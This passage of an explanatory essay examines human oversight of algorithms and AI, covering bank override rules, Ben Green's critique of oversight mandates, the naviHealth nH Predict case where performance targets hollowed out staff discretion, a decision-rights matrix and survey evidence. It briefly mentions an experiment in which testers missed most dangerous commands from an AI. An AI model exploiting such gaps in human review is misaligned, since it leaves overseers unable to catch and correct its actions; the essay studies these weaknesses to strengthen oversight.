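In their 2011 guidance on model risk, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency told US banks to track how overrides perform. The regulators said that a model often needs revision if its override rate is high or if overrides consistently improve on its results. When overrides do improve on the results, revising the model builds into it what bank officers had learned in practice.

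The EU's Capital Requirements Regulation of 2013 goes well beyond what Article 14 requires for AI in general. A bank that uses its own credit ratings to calculate how much capital it must hold has to document when people may override a rating and who approves overrides. It must also analyse how the overridden loans performed, including the results for each person responsible. This is close to the log that the bail study needed, though it has the same difficulty with small numbers.

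### Does a human in the loop excuse a bad system?

Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, made the best-known case against relying on laws that require human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green examined 41 such policies from around the world and argued that they had two faults.

The first is that the policies expect an official to notice when an algorithm is wrong, and the research Green reviewed suggested that people do this badly, even with explanations or training. The second is that, if the oversight does not work, requiring it gives false reassurance. An agency can then adopt a faulty or controversial algorithm on the grounds that a person has the final say. When something goes wrong, the official who used the system is blamed rather than the people who bought or built it.

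Green proposed that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all and present evidence that its planned form of human oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review and reject the plan.

Some financial regulators seem to share part of this concern. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, suggested that keeping overall accountability matters more than having a human in the loop. An accountability requirement has the advantage that a bank can't meet it simply by adding a reviewer, but on its own it doesn't help the bank decide which reviews to drop.

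The main reply is that oversight can be designed and tested like any other part of a system. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions for an effective overseer: enough power over the system and its effects, access to the relevant facts, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. An organisation can check for each condition, for example by finding out whether reviewers see evidence that the AI did not have, or whether they are too tired to use it.

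The evidence supports the reply in some settings. Radiologists in the Swedish trial worked well with an AI under a carefully designed rule, but professional testers missed most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. The Swedish trial is evidence against the claim that people can't oversee AI, but hardly against Green's proposal, which requires the same kind of testing. The remaining disagreement is about the default. Green would keep the algorithm out until someone shows that the oversight works. The AI Act requires systems that people can oversee effectively, but it lets much of the proof depend on standards that a committee has yet to publish.

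Green's default is harder to justify when the existing human process is poor. The bail judges did worse than the algorithm on average, so an agency that delays a tool because nobody can oversee it well may be keeping a worse process in place. The agency would need to compare the tool and its human oversight together with its current process.

### When a target cancels the right to override

Written rules rarely mention Sterz and colleagues' last condition, fitting intentions, so it is easy to overlook. TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions* quotes Dan Leiva, who advises companies on AI, as arguing that nobody will say the AI is wrong unless they have the authority to do so without being penalised. A performance target can be such a penalty even when the policy manual gives staff full discretion.

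The most prominent example comes from naviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020. It managed nursing home and rehabilitation care for older Americans who had left hospital. Its software, nH Predict, compared each patient with past patients to estimate how long the care would last. In November 2023 the health news site STAT reported, citing internal documents and former employees, that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 3% of the predicted length, and later within 1%. Staff who missed the target risked being disciplined or losing their jobs.

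One per cent of a 17-day stay is about four hours. If the target applied to a whole caseload, workers would have a little more room. Ten patients with predicted stays of 17 days each add up to 170 days, and 1% of that is 1.7 days. A worker who thought one patient needed five more days would have to cut more than three days from the others' stays. The worker would still have the written right to depart from the prediction, but using it for one patient would take care away from another.

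A target like this also makes the evidence about the tool unreliable. If staff bring actual stays into line with predicted ones, the algorithm will look more accurate in the records than it is, and a new version trained on those records will repeat its mistakes. A manager looking only at the records would see little reason for overrides.

UnitedHealth replied that nH Predict did not make coverage decisions. It described the tool as a guide that helped inform families and care providers about what a patient might need, and said that it based coverage on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. (Medicare is the American public insurance programme for older people, and private insurers run some of its plans.) The company's account may accurately describe the formal rule, but the dispute is about whether staff could in practice reach a different answer from the guide.

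In the same month, the families of two deceased patients sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota. The company said the case had no merit. The complaint alleged that more than 90% of the denials that patients appealed were reversed, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. By those figures, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals, of which at least 18 would succeed. The patients who appealed probably had stronger cases than the rest, so the share of wrong denials among the other 9,980 is unknown. In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims but allowed two to continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. The ruling did not establish whether the allegations were true.

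In February 2024 Medicare's regulator clarified that insurers could use an algorithm to help predict how long a patient would need care, but could not end coverage on the basis of the prediction alone. The rule would prohibit a system that cut off payments automatically. It is less clear that it would prohibit a person from signing each decision while trying to stay within 1% of the algorithm's prediction, because the insurer can point to a human decision in every file. Anyone auditing an override rule should therefore read the bonus scheme and performance reviews as well as the policy.

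### A matrix for assigning decisions

Companies also write rules for reasons of their own, and consultants and business schools offer tools to help. One example is MIT CISR's *Designing Decision Rights for AI* (2026), which builds on the distinction between ambiguity and risk by naming the four combinations and dividing each decision into three activities. Framing means defining the problem and the limits. Acting means gathering information, choosing and carrying out the choice. Learning means following the results and updating the system.

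| Decision | Frame | Act | Learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine (clear, low risk) | People set the rules in advance | AI | AI, while a process owner watches for patterns |
| Consequential (clear, high risk) | People set guardrails and the acceptable risk | AI, while people monitor it and handle exceptions | A named risk owner with authority to change the AI |
| Exploratory (ambiguous, low risk) | People and AI together | AI, while people monitor it | The people or teams who use the AI |
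| Strategic (ambiguous, high risk) | A senior executive | People, with support from AI | A senior executive |

Leaders at One NZ, a telecoms company, decided that an AI agent must never quote a customer a wrong price. That limit helps determine which customer requests agents may handle alone. Every agent has a named business owner who answers for its results. The chief financial officer was the owner of an agent that reconciles accounts, while a finance specialist on the AI team looked after it day to day.

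The column for learning is the most useful part of the matrix, because most written rules specify who decides but few specify who must find out how the decisions turned out. The routine row is the least convincing, because it leaves learning largely to the system in the most numerous cases. Balasubramanian, Ye and Xu's argument about narrowing experience applies there if the AI always chooses the same way. The categories can also go out of date without anyone noticing. One NZ's marketing teams began by using AI for ideas, which people could easily reject, and are now developing campaigns that agents run from start to finish. MIT CISR treats this as a move from exploratory to strategic decisions, which should bring a senior executive into the process.

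The matrix is based on 30 interviews with 27 executives at nine large companies in 2025 and 2026. The interviews can show how executives think about dividing up decisions and provide workable examples, but they include no comparison with companies that divided decisions differently. One NZ also approved some of the material about itself. The claim that companies which get this right will move faster, reduce risk and build trust is a prediction, as stated in the briefing.

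### What surveys report about cost and practice

Human oversight can be the largest cost of running an AI agent. *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a Business Times opinion piece by an executive at the database company MongoDB, cites a McKinsey analysis of a banking customer-service agent. Oversight made up 70–75% of the agent's variable running costs, and model usage fees made up 20–25%. At the midpoints of these ranges, halving the model's price would cut these costs by about 11%, while halving the time people spend on oversight would cut them by about 36%.

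This is one case, and the percentages leave out fixed costs such as building the agent. They also don't show that the bank is spending too much, which depends on how many errors its reviewers catch. The industry has not yet collected that evidence, as the article points out. Until then, a high share gives managers a strong reason to cut reviews, whether or not the reviews work.

In McKinsey's 2025 survey on the state of AI, which had 1,993 respondents in 105 countries, 65% of "high performers" had defined how and when people need to validate a model's outputs, compared with 23% of other organisations. High performers were only about 6% of the sample, so roughly a quarter of all respondents worked for an organisation with such a rule. That is low for such a basic rule, although some of the others probably have unwritten habits that serve the same purpose.

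Rules for agents seem to be rarer still. Deloitte surveyed 3,235 business and technology leaders in 24 countries for its 2026 report on AI in companies. According to TechTarget, 21% of respondents said they had a mature model for governing AI agents, and 74% of companies planned to deploy agents within two years. A cautious bank may apply a higher standard of maturity than a software start-up, and some of the other 79% may have had few agents to govern.

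The survey closest to the claim about organisational learning is *Learning to Manage Uncertainty, With AI*, from MIT Sloan Management Review and the Boston Consulting Group. Ransbotham, Kiron and colleagues surveyed 3,467 people and interviewed nine executives. Five questions measured how well the organisation learns in general, and four measured how much its people and systems learn with AI.

| Organisation's score | Share of organisations | Reports some revenue benefit from AI | Agrees that AI will help it manage uncertainty |
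|---|---|---|---|
| Low on both | 59% | 71% | 53% |
| High on general learning only | 14% | 72% | 58% |
| High on learning with AI only | 12% | 79% | 76% |
| High on both | 15% | 99% | 82% |

Organisations that scored high on both kinds of learning were much more likely to report revenue from AI. General learning alone made almost no difference, at 72% compared with 71%, so the survey offers little evidence that good general habits are enough to profit from AI. The revenue question also covers only whether there was a benefit, not its size or whether it exceeded the cost.

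Among organisations with low scores on both, 39% felt prepared for the loss of knowledge when experienced staff leave, compared with 83% of those with high scores on both. This would be expected if organisations that learn well store their knowledge somewhere other than in people's heads. But an organisation can feel prepared and still lose the knowledge, and Ransbotham and colleagues did not check what happened after anyone left.

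### Why the successful firms may not owe it to their rules

The pattern in these surveys can arise even when validation rules do nothing, as a simple example shows. The surveys alone therefore don't establish that a firm should write such rules or improve its learning in order to make money from AI.

Suppose half of 100 firms are well run. Among the well-run firms, 60% have a rule for checking AI outputs and 60% profit from AI. Among the others, both figures are 20%. Within each group, firms with the rule are as likely to profit as firms without it.

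| | Well-run firms | Other firms | Total | Firms that profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a rule | 30 | 10 | 40 | 18 + 2 = 20 (50%) |
| Without a rule | 20 | 40 | 60 | 12 + 8 = 20 (33%) |

A survey of these firms would find that half of those with a rule profited from AI, compared with a third of those without one, even though good management produced the whole difference. Better data or a larger budget could create the same kind of gap, and a survey can adjust for such factors only if it measures them well.

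Financial success with AI may also be a cause of written rules rather than a result. A firm that already earns money from AI has more systems to govern and can afford people to write the rules. In the MIT Sloan and BCG survey, the same person usually judged both how well the organisation learned and how much it gained. Someone enthusiastic about a successful project may rate both highly, which could account for part of the 28-point gap in reported revenue.

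McKinsey's comparison is also easy to misread, because it groups firms by success and then compares their practices. In a sample of 1,000 firms, about 60 would be high performers. Of those, 39 would have a validation rule, as would about 216 of the other 940. So around 15% of firms with a rule would be high performers, compared with about 3% of those without one. The rule may well help, but even if it accounted for the entire difference, most firms that adopted one would not become high performers.

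None of these surveys recorded what the rules contained, whether staff followed them or how often an override was right. A firm that requires a signature on every output and a firm that tests its reviewers with planted errors could both truthfully report that they had defined when people must check the AI. A better study would compare similar firms that adopted the same rule at different times, for reasons unrelated to how well their AI was performing. Singapore's new guidelines are unlikely to allow this, because they take effect for every financial institution on the same day.
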